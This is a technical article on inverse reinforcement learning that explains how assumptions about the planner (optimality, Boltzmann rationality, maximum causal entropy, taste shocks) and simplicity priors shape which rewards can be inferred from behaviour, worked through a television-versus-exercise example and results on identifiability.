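# Structural assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning: fixed planners and simplicity priors

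## Inferring wants from behaviour: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does, and the term also covers the methods that try to solve it. The observed agent, usually a person, is called the demonstrator. The methods represent its wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and they look for a reward function that would account for the demonstrator's choices. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng first treated it formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

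Inferring wants from behaviour has varied uses. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Russell proposed a more ambitious use, as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give this proposal as the reason for their interest in the method.

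Wants are hard to infer from behaviour because behaviour also depends on how a person turns wants into actions. Someone who watches television every evening may like television best, or may prefer to exercise but keep giving in to temptation. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method that picks one explanation must assume something about how this person turns wants into actions.

### States, actions and long-run value

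The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of acting over time. At each step the agent is in some state, which holds everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. It takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward function R gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. (Some authors let the number depend on the next state as well.)

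Rewards that come later count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it arrives in one step and 8.1 if it arrives in two.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, the probability of each action. Two quantities measure how good a policy is in the long run. The value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. The value Q^π(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

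Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V^π of the next state)

The optimal value functions, V⋆ and Q⋆, belong to an agent that takes an action with the highest Q⋆ in every state. Regret is the gap between the optimal value and the value a policy π achieves, V⋆(s) − V^π(s), measured by the true reward. It is the natural way to judge an inferred reward function because we usually care how much a person would lose if someone acted on the inference.

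In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the machine looks for a good policy. This works well for chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but not for cleaning a table, because nobody quite knows how to weigh a clean table against a broken glass. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has a record of states, actions and next states, but no rewards, and has to infer the reward function R. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases in a similar way, but AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that work on such "revealed preferences" mostly concerns single decisions. In inverse reinforcement learning, each choice changes which choices come next.

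### Why infer a reward at all

An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour does not need to infer a reward. Behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents alongside inverse reinforcement learning, fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. It needs no theory of what the demonstrator wanted, but it also copies the demonstrator's mistakes.

One reason to infer the reward is that a machine that optimises for a driver's goals can, in principle, drive better than the driver. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire (2007) with showing that a method of this kind can find a policy that outperforms the human's.

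Knowing what people want also helps predict what they will do in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world and has hardly varied it. A summary of how Danes buy cars under that tax is little help in predicting what they would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want, then computed how the market would settle under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Ng and Russell had this advantage in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The claim is true of the right reward function, but a wrong one that fits the old circumstances can fail in new ones, and the observer may have no warning.

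The observer may also simply want to understand the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why this use is the most demanding: an engineer who uses an inferred reward to imitate an expert does not much care whether it matches the expert's real intentions, provided that the imitation improves. Someone who wants to know what a patient or a voter values cares only about that match.

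### The planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the link between wants and actions as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes whatever makes a person effective or ineffective at getting what they want, such as foresight, habit, forgetfulness and weakness of will. It is much the same as what Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The demonstrator is then a planner-reward pair (p, R), and any pair that yields the observed policy is a decomposition of that policy.

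With this in hand one can see why no inference gets started without an assumption about p. To compare candidate reward functions, the observer needs to know how probable the observed policy would be under each of them. That probability is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The first factor is the probability that planner p, given reward R, produces the policy π. It is 1 or 0 for a planner that always produces the same policy from a given reward. The second factor, P(p), is the planner's plausibility before any behaviour is observed. For such planners, the sum is therefore the total prior plausibility of those that would turn R into π.

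The wants an observer infers from behaviour depend on how likely the observer thinks each planner is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose the observer considers only two reward functions, "values smoking" and "values having quit", and two planners, one that always does what the reward function ranks highest and one that always gives in to cravings. Both planners turn "values smoking" into daily smoking, so the likelihood of that reward is 1. Only the craving planner turns "values having quit" into daily smoking, so the likelihood of that reward equals the prior probability of the craving planner. Unless the observer already had strong reasons to favour one reward, a prior of 0.01 will lead to the conclusion that the person almost certainly values smoking, while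 a prior of 0.9 will leave the observer hardly leaning either way. Watching the same person smoke for another year would not change either likelihood.

Armstrong and Mindermann state that the likelihood is undefined without P(p), the probability distribution over planners. A uniform distribution is also a choice of P(p), and usually a strange one. They concede that an observer who wants only the reward does not need the planner for its own sake, but the observer still has to model the planner to infer the reward.

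### Scarce data, ambiguous data and a wrong planner

An inferred reward function can be wrong for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest problem is a shortage of data. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet companies have brief records of very many people but rarely a long record of any one person, which makes long-term plans hard to detect. For example, a log may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam the student was preparing for. Longer and fuller records help with this. Theoretical work often sets the problem aside by giving the observer the demonstrator's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann do this, so their observer can already predict the demonstrator perfectly and would learn nothing from further observation.

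Even if the observer knows the entire policy and the right planner, many reward functions can lead to that policy. For example, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so an observer who assumes an optimal demonstrator can never rule that function out. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) notes that infinitely many reward functions make any given policy optimal. The reward is then only partially identifiable, which means that unlimited data can only narrow it down to a known set of alternatives. One response is to keep adding assumptions until a single reward remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues for describing the set instead, which seems more honest, since some members of the set differ in ways that don't affect what anyone should do.

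Assuming the wrong planner, or misspecification, is worse in one respect, because the observer may arrive at a single, confident answer that is false. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know all the relevant facts will infer that this person likes walking. The inferred reward can be wrong even if it fits the behaviour well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers an observer who assumes unlimited attention when the demonstrators' attention is limited, and allows that there may always be some sensible reward function that still captures the behaviour well enough. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the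 actions correctly.

In practice, a gap in the data can also be a wrong assumption about the planner. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look at settings such as healthcare, where the record may omit something that the clinician could see. A sound decision then looks like a poor one, and the inferred reward is distorted to explain it. More records with the same gap would not fix this, because the observer has in effect assumed a planner that works from the wrong information.

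### Two structural assumptions

The most common approach is to fix the planner. The observer picks one planner, p₀, before seeing the data and does not revise it. P(p) then puts all its probability on p₀, the sum above reduces to P(π | R, p₀), and only the reward remains unknown. In most methods, p₀ is a perfect optimiser, a Boltzmann-rational agent (which takes better actions more often but does not always take the best), or the closely related maximum causal entropy model. Fixing the planner makes the problem solvable by computer, but the observer must then attribute any systematic mistake outside p₀ to the reward function or random noise.

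The other assumption is a simplicity prior, which is any rule that favours the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. A mild form penalises large rewards. The most general form assigns lower probability to hypotheses that take a longer computer program to express, even at its shortest. Scientists and statisticians routinely use the same idea, and it is a reasonable way to break ties among reward functions once the planner is settled. If the observer applied it to planners and rewards together, P(p) would no longer be an arbitrary choice, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pair that explains a person's behaviour is generally not the true one.

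Methods often make both assumptions, using a fixed planner to connect reward to behaviour and a simplicity prior to choose among the rewards that fit that behaviour.

### Television or exercise

We can compare these assumptions using an example with two actions. Each evening a person chooses between television and exercise. Television gives a reward of x at once, and exercise gives a reward of y one step later. The observer has watched long enough that sampling error is negligible, and knows that the person chooses television 73% of the time. The odds of choosing television are therefore about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is about 1.

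The true values, which the observer cannot see, are x = 1.5 and y = 2. The person's planner is present-biased, meaning that it puts too much weight on immediate rewards. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1, a reward one step away a weight of 0.25 and a reward two steps away a weight of 0.225. Nearly all of the drop comes in the first step. The second step reduces the weight by only a tenth, as an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 would.

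This is a simplified version of a familiar behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a person who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research that finds people closer to this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, than to discounting at a constant rate.

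In this planner, the log-odds of choosing television equal its weighted reward minus that of exercise. The difference is 1.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, which gives the observed 73%.

By the person's own reward, discounted at 0.9 a step, exercise is the better choice, worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against 1.5 for television. The person loses 0.3 with each evening of television and chooses television 73% of the time, so the average regret is about 0.22 an evening. The example is set up so that the 0.9 expresses what the person really wants and the 0.25 expresses a weakness. The observer knows only when each reward arrives and how often the person chooses television, and has to work out x and y from that.

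## Planners that are assumed in advance

Optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy each relate a reward function to behaviour by a different formula. For the person who chooses television 73% of the time, each formula constrains x and y, the rewards for television and exercise.

For simplicity, suppose each evening's choice does not affect later evenings, and the observer assumes an ordinary discount factor of 0.9. Television is then worth x, and exercise is worth 0.9y.

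### Optimality

An optimal agent takes only actions that have the highest long-run value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) ≥ Q⋆(s, a′) for every action a′

Ng and Russell assumed this planner in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If several actions tie for best, any mixture of them satisfies the condition, so the planner needs a tie-breaking rule to return a single policy.

Optimality makes the inverse problem fairly easy to compute. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's test for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the demonstrator takes action a₁ in state s. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. What remains is that a₁ must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that follow any other action:

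Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) for every action a

The sums run over the possible next states s′. For a known policy, V^π is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all these inequalities.

The trouble is that a suboptimal act has probability zero under this planner, so a single slip in a thousand choices rules out the true reward function. In the example, the person sometimes watches television and sometimes exercises. An optimal agent would do both only if they were worth exactly the same:

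x = 0.9y

The 73% figure doesn't affect this equation, which would be the same if the person watched television on 51% or 99% of evenings. The constraint would loosen to x ≥ 0.9y only if the person never exercised.

Many rewards usually pass Ng and Russell's test, so the two proposed choosing one under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a margin. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues required a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from what the demonstrator did. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues later objected that margin methods in general presuppose a demonstration that is clearly better than the alternatives. They argued that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the observer's list of things the demonstrator might care about always leaves something out.

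### Boltzmann rationality

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the expert is infallible. Their expert still tries to maximise total reward, but a better action is only more likely, not certain:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. A function that turns values into probabilities this way is called a softmax. The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches an optimal one. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

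When we compare two actions, the normalizing sum cancels, so the log-odds of one against the other are β times the difference in their long-run values. A suboptimal action is therefore a mistake, and its probability relative to the best action falls exponentially as the gap in value grows. At β = 1, an action whose long-run value is 0.3 below that of the best action is 74% as likely, and one whose value is 3 below is only 5% as likely.

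In the example the log-odds of television are 1, so at β = 1 the constraint is:

x − 0.9y = 1

This is a line of possible rewards that includes x = 1, y = 0 and x = 10, y = 10. Television is the better choice everywhere on the line. The true values, x = 1.5 and y = 2, give −0.3 and are not on it.

At β = 2 the right-hand side would be 0.5, and as β grows it shrinks towards zero, which is the optimal agent's tie. The observer cannot learn β separately from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix β by convention. For the closely related entropy model, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the equivalent constant to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. A reward of 1 then means one unit of log-odds, so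 its size can be interpreted only relative to how noisy the person's choices are.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated experts not built to follow the Boltzmann formula. They generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One expert learned by trial and error, and they stopped it before it reached the best policy. The other maximised reward over a limited number of steps ahead. Their method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and policies based on its rewards lost less value. This is encouraging, but both experts were closer to optimal than people often are.

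### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues developed a different model of noisy behaviour between 2008 and 2010. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the field's most popular formulation, partly because methods built on it had scaled to large problems while Bayesian ones had not. Ziebart and colleagues applied an early version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data.

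The agent in this model maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step:

expected total of γᵗ × [R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ))]

Here t counts steps and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is: H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). All logarithms here are natural. An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0, and one equally likely to take either of two actions has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69. The weight α sets how much randomness is worth.

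The word "causal" means that the bonus covers only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it chooses. The 2008 version by Ziebart and colleagues used the entropy of whole trajectories, which also includes randomness in how the environment responds. Gleave and Toyer explain that this makes the agent favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The two versions are equivalent when every action has a predictable result.

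To find the best policy, the agent solves a pair of equations known as the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V_soft of the next state)

V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α)

The policy is then a softmax of the soft values:

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a′) / α)

The ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal agent have the same structure, except that the value of a state is the value of its best action. Kang derives the logarithm by considering a single state, where the agent picks probabilities q(a) that sum to 1 and maximise the average of Q_soft plus α times the entropy. At the maximum, Q_soft(s, a) − α log q(a) must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability between actions. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α), and substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the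 formula for V_soft. The equations have exactly one solution, which a computer can find by starting from any guess and applying them repeatedly.

An observer can derive the same policy without assuming that the demonstrator likes randomness. Suppose the observer can measure some features of the behaviour, such as how many hills a driver climbs and how many miles of motorway the driver uses. Many policies would produce the same averages as the demonstrations. Ziebart proposed choosing the one with the highest causal entropy, because it assumes least beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer work through the mathematics of this problem. Solving it gives each feature a weight, and the weighted features serve as the reward function. But interpreting the weights as what the demonstrator wants still requires assuming that the demonstrator chooses according to the formula above.

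### Planning for one's own randomness

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both use a softmax, so people often confuse them, but they apply it to different values. A Boltzmann-rational agent uses Q⋆, the value of an action if all later choices are optimal, even though its own later choices may not be. A maximum causal entropy agent uses Q_soft, which accounts for the randomness of its future choices and includes the entropy bonus for that randomness.

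In this example, an agent chooses between roads that each lead to a junction, where it acts once more and then stops. With β and α both set to 1, the junctions have these values on arrival. The last column is for an agent that expects to slip as often as the other two but gets no bonus for randomness.

| Actions at the junction | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy | Expects slips, no bonus |
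|---|---|---|---|
| Two, worth 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Two, worth 1 and −1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| One, worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Boltzmann-rational agent has no preference among the roads. When the maximum causal entropy agent chooses between the roads to the first two junctions, with a discount of 0.9, it takes the road to the junction with no bad option 62% of the time. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum causal entropy model on similar grounds. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections because missing a connection would cause a long delay, and a model in which the agent favours plans where mistakes matter little roughly captures this preference.

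The defence only partly succeeds. Someone who merely knew they were prone to slips would value the junction with no wrong turn more highly than the one where a wrong turn loses reward. The maximum causal entropy agent ranks them the other way round, because the bonus outweighs the expected loss. In general, V_soft is never lower than the value of the best action, so an extra option can't make a state worse, however bad the option is.

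In the television example, the person has nothing further to decide after the evening's choice, so maximum causal entropy with α = 1 gives the same constraint as the Boltzmann planner, x − 0.9y = 1. If choosing exercise led to a second choice between running and swimming, each with a reward of y, the maximum causal entropy agent would value exercise at 0.9 × (y + 0.69), and its constraint would become x − 0.9y = 1.62. The Boltzmann constraint would not change.

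### Taste shocks

Economists derived the soft Bellman equations in a different way some twenty years before Ziebart. They assumed that agents optimise, and an optimal policy nearly always prescribes a single action in each state. But people in the same recorded circumstances do different things, and a model that allows only one action gives the others zero probability.

John Rust's 1987 solution assumes that the observer sees only part of the state. In each period, every action a carries an extra reward ε(a), called a taste shock, which the agent knows before choosing and the observer never sees. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Its choices look random to the observer, even though it makes no mistakes and does not value randomness.

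Rust assumed that the shocks were independent across actions and periods and followed a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail of high values. If the shocks have mean zero and scale parameter σ, the probability that action a has the highest value, shock included, is exp(Q(s, a)/σ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The expected value of the best action, shock included, is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). These are the policy and V_soft from the entropy model, with σ in place of α. Kang proves that when σ and α are both 1, the two models give the same long-run values, policy and probability for every possible record of behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them.

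Rust's model corresponds to maximum causal entropy rather than to Boltzmann rationality because his agent anticipates future shocks and its chance to respond to them. The entropy bonus is then the average shock attached to the action the agent chooses. In the example, the person exercises on 27% of evenings, and on those evenings the shock in favour of exercise averages 1.31. On television evenings, the shock in favour of television averages only 0.31, because the more likely choice doesn't require as large a shock. The odd ranking of junctions also makes sense for this agent, since a shock will occasionally make a usually bad action the best choice, so having the option is worth something.

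Both models fit the 73% perfectly, but they disagree about what a suboptimal act is. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, with x − 0.9y = 1, every evening of exercise is a mistake that loses 1 unit of reward, and a helpful friend would try to prevent it. In Rust's model, the person felt like exercising that evening, and the friend should not interfere.

The economists Rawat and Rust find the taste shocks easier to justify, and say it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They concede that the assumptions about the shocks are restrictive and that economists adopted them largely for convenience. The Gumbel distribution gives exact formulas, whereas a normal distribution would need heavy computation. Assuming that shocks are independent across periods rules out lasting influences, such as a mood that persists all week.

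If the discount factor is zero, as van der Laan and colleagues point out, the model reduces to the multinomial logit, a standard model of single choices. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry rule:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Developers usually assume Boltzmann rationality when they train language models on human comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one, and the developers fit a reward function r that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. If raters pick reply A over reply B 73% of the time, the fitted reward for A is about 1 higher than for B. The planner is fixed, with β = 1 for every rater and every pair of replies. If raters share a bias, such as one toward long answers, the fitted reward includes it because the planner can't represent it.

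### What else the observer has assumed

All these formulas contain quantities that the observer must supply, and each of them affects the inferred reward.

The discount factor is the most obvious example. If the observer thinks that the person looks only one step ahead, and so ignores the later benefit of exercise, the discount factor is 0. With β = 1, the constraint is then x = 1, and y is unrestricted, so it could be 2 or 2,000. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because observed choices do not determine it without further assumptions or other information.

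The observer also has to specify what the person believes. The standard methods assume that people know the true probabilities of what follows each action, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust warn that even methods that seem to avoid this assumption, because they never estimate those probabilities, still make it. If the person thinks that exercise has only an even chance of working, the constraint at a discount of 0.9 is x − 0.45y = 1. In a study of professional tennis described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues instead took the reward as given (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim. They could do this because hardly anybody doubts that a tennis player wants to win, but the observer can't be as sure of the reward for most behaviour.

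The set of options matters too, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them. Suppose the observer records television as two channels, which the person watches equally often. Each channel then has a probability of about 37%, the log-odds of either one against exercise are 0.31, and the constraint becomes x − 0.9y = 0.31, even though the person's behaviour is the same as before. Similarly, if the observer lists an option that the person never thought of, the observer will wrongly conclude that the person rejected it.

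Finally, the planner usually has to stay the same over time. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy does not change during the record or respond to earlier events, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate choices. Gleave and Toyer let the policy vary with the time left before a fixed end, but the reward function stays constant. Neither allows for someone forming a habit or changing their mind. Someone who chose television on 96% of winter evenings and 50% of summer evenings would average 73% over equal numbers of each. From that average, the observer would infer that x − 0.9y = 1, but applying the same formula to each season separately gives about 3.2 in winter and 0 in summer.

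## What stays undetermined when the planner is known

A person's behaviour does not determine their reward function, even if the observer is right about the planner, the discount factor, the list of options and the person's beliefs, and has a record long enough to show the exact probability of every action in every state.

Suppose instead that the person in the television example really does discount at 0.9 a step, chooses by the maximum causal entropy formula with α = 1, and gets x = 2.8 from television and y = 2 from exercise. Television is worth 2.8 and exercise 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the log-odds of television are 1 and the person watches it 73% of the time, as before. The observer's constraint, x = 1 + 0.9y, is now correct, but every other pair (x, y) on that line fits equally well, and the observer can't tell them apart by watching more evenings of the same kind.

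### Optimal demonstrators

The ambiguity is worst when the demonstrator is optimal. To see this, it helps to write Ng and Russell's test entirely in terms of the reward. Let R list the reward of each state, let P₁ hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's own actions, and let Pₐ hold those under some other action a. Then V^π = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when

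(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

in every state. If R is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so the zero reward passes whatever the demonstrator did. So does any reward that is the same in every state. If one reward passes, a thousand times that reward passes too, and the sum of any two passing rewards also passes. Insisting on a strict inequality would exclude zero itself, but a millionth of any reward that passes strictly would still pass.

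Skalse and Abate describe every reward compatible with the behaviour of a demonstrator who takes each optimal action with positive probability. An action this demonstrator never takes must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward if the demonstrator ever avoids an option. To generate the compatible rewards, an observer chooses any number ψ(s) as the optimal value of each state s. The reward must then make the demonstrator's actions in s worth exactly ψ(s) and every other action worth less, by any amount. Optimal behaviour therefore shows which actions are best but not by how much. If the person never exercises, for example, x must exceed 0.9y but could do so by any amount.

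Skalse and Abate also prove that the tie-breaking assumption is necessary. If an optimal demonstrator breaks ties in any other way, the behaviour does not even determine which policies are optimal, because the observer can't tell whether an action the demonstrator didn't take was worse or equally good.

### All the rewards behind one policy

A noisy demonstrator reveals more, because its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a formula for all the rewards that produce a given policy under maximum causal entropy.

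With α = 1, V_soft(s) is the logarithm of the sum that normalises the softmax, so the policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

Taking logarithms gives

log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

Substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q_soft(s, a) and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γ × (expected V_soft of the next state)

So any reward that produces π has this form. The observer knows the first term but not V_soft, which depends on the reward itself.

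It turns out that V_soft could be anything. Choose any function v, which means any number for each state, and define

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

To check that this reward produces π, suppose its soft value function is v. The value of each action is then r(s, a) plus γ times the expected v of the next state, which equals log π(a | s) + v(s). The exponentials of these values sum to exp(v(s)) because the probabilities π(a | s) sum to 1. The logarithm of that sum is v(s), so v also satisfies the other soft Bellman equation. Since the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, v is the soft value function of r, and the agent chooses a with probability exp(log π(a | s) + v(s) − v(s)) = π(a | s).

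The derivation requires π to have full support, meaning that it gives every action nonzero probability in every state, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. It works for any policy that meets this condition, including a foolish one. Each choice of v gives a reward for which the planner produces exactly that policy.

With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The 100 left undetermined are the values of v, one for each state.

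The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward equal to log π(a | s). In the example, television then gives −0.31 and exercise gives −1.31. This reward only restates how often the person does each thing, so it doesn't explain what the person wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by showing that a standard form of entropy-based inverse reinforcement learning, when it searches over rewards of this form, is equivalent to behaviour cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood. They also extend the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to very general ones, including continuous ones such as positions and steering angles.

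The log-policy reward can still be used to compare policies. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that replacing the true reward with it changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. In the example, the difference between always watching television and always exercising is −0.31 − (−1.31) = 1, which matches the true difference of 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. They use this result to estimate, without finding the true reward, how much an agent would gain or lose if a platform removed an option or a hospital limited the treatments it offers. But the comparison is valid only under the transition probabilities and discount factor that produced the behaviour.

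Boltzmann rationality leaves the same number of unknowns. The observed odds fix the differences between the Q⋆ values in each state, but not their level. Once the observer picks a value for the best action in each state, the other Q⋆ values and the reward follow.

### Shaping and redistribution

Two rewards that produce the same maximum causal entropy policy differ only in their v. Let Φ(s) be the first v minus the second. The second reward then equals the first plus γ times the expected Φ of the next state, minus Φ(s). Researchers call this potential shaping, and usually write it for rewards that may depend on the next state s′ as well:

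R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next after discounting, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

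*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an everyday example of the ambiguity. Someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

The line of rewards in the television example is also a case of shaping. Choosing exercise gives no immediate reward but takes the person to a state, "has exercised", that gives a reward of y one step later. If that state has a potential of −c and the start of the evening has a potential of −0.9c, the reward for having exercised becomes y + c and the reward for television becomes x + 0.9c. The immediate reward for exercise stays at zero because the two potentials cancel. Raising y by c and x by 0.9c moves the rewards along the line x = 1 + 0.9y.

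If the reward depends on the next state, the observer can also move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the predicted behavior, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. If a coin is fair, a gambler who gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails will bet as often as one who gets 5 either way. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything. Cao and colleagues did not encounter this ambiguity because they considered only rewards that depend on the state and action.

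Building on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy and a maximum causal entropy policy each determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so if the assumed planner is correct and the person's circumstances stay the same, any reward the observer picks that fits the policy will rank all policies correctly. If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer cannot detect these changes or many others. Except in problems with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently.

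### Experiments that would separate the rewards

Some of this ambiguity would disappear if the observer saw the same person in other circumstances. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer might fail to identify a reward. Representational unidentifiability arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can remove it. For example, doubling every reward or adding 5 to every reward doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the observer has seen too few environments. Two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in all of those but to different behaviour in another.

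Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which to watch an optimal agent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the result: by choosing them one after another, the observer can find a reward that differs from the true one only by a constant. (For an optimal agent, one must also fix the scale by convention.)

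In the television example, an experiment could be as simple as delaying the reward for exercise by one more step. Exercise is then worth 0.81y, and the person watches television about 76% of the time, a log-odds of 1.18. The observer now has two equations:

x − 0.9y = 1

x − 0.81y = 1.18

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.09y = 0.18, so y = 2 and x = 2.8. The original ambiguity was experimental.

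This experiment would be impractical, though. An error of 0.01 in either log-odds changes the inferred y by 0.11. To get the standard error of y down to 0.2, the observer would need about 33,000 evenings, or 90 years, under each delay. An identifiability result assumes unlimited data, so it does not guarantee that any realistic amount will be enough.

### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward of maximum causal entropy agents up to a constant from their behavior in two environments, if the environments are different enough. The agents in both must have the same reward, and the observer must know both environments' transition probabilities and discount factors.

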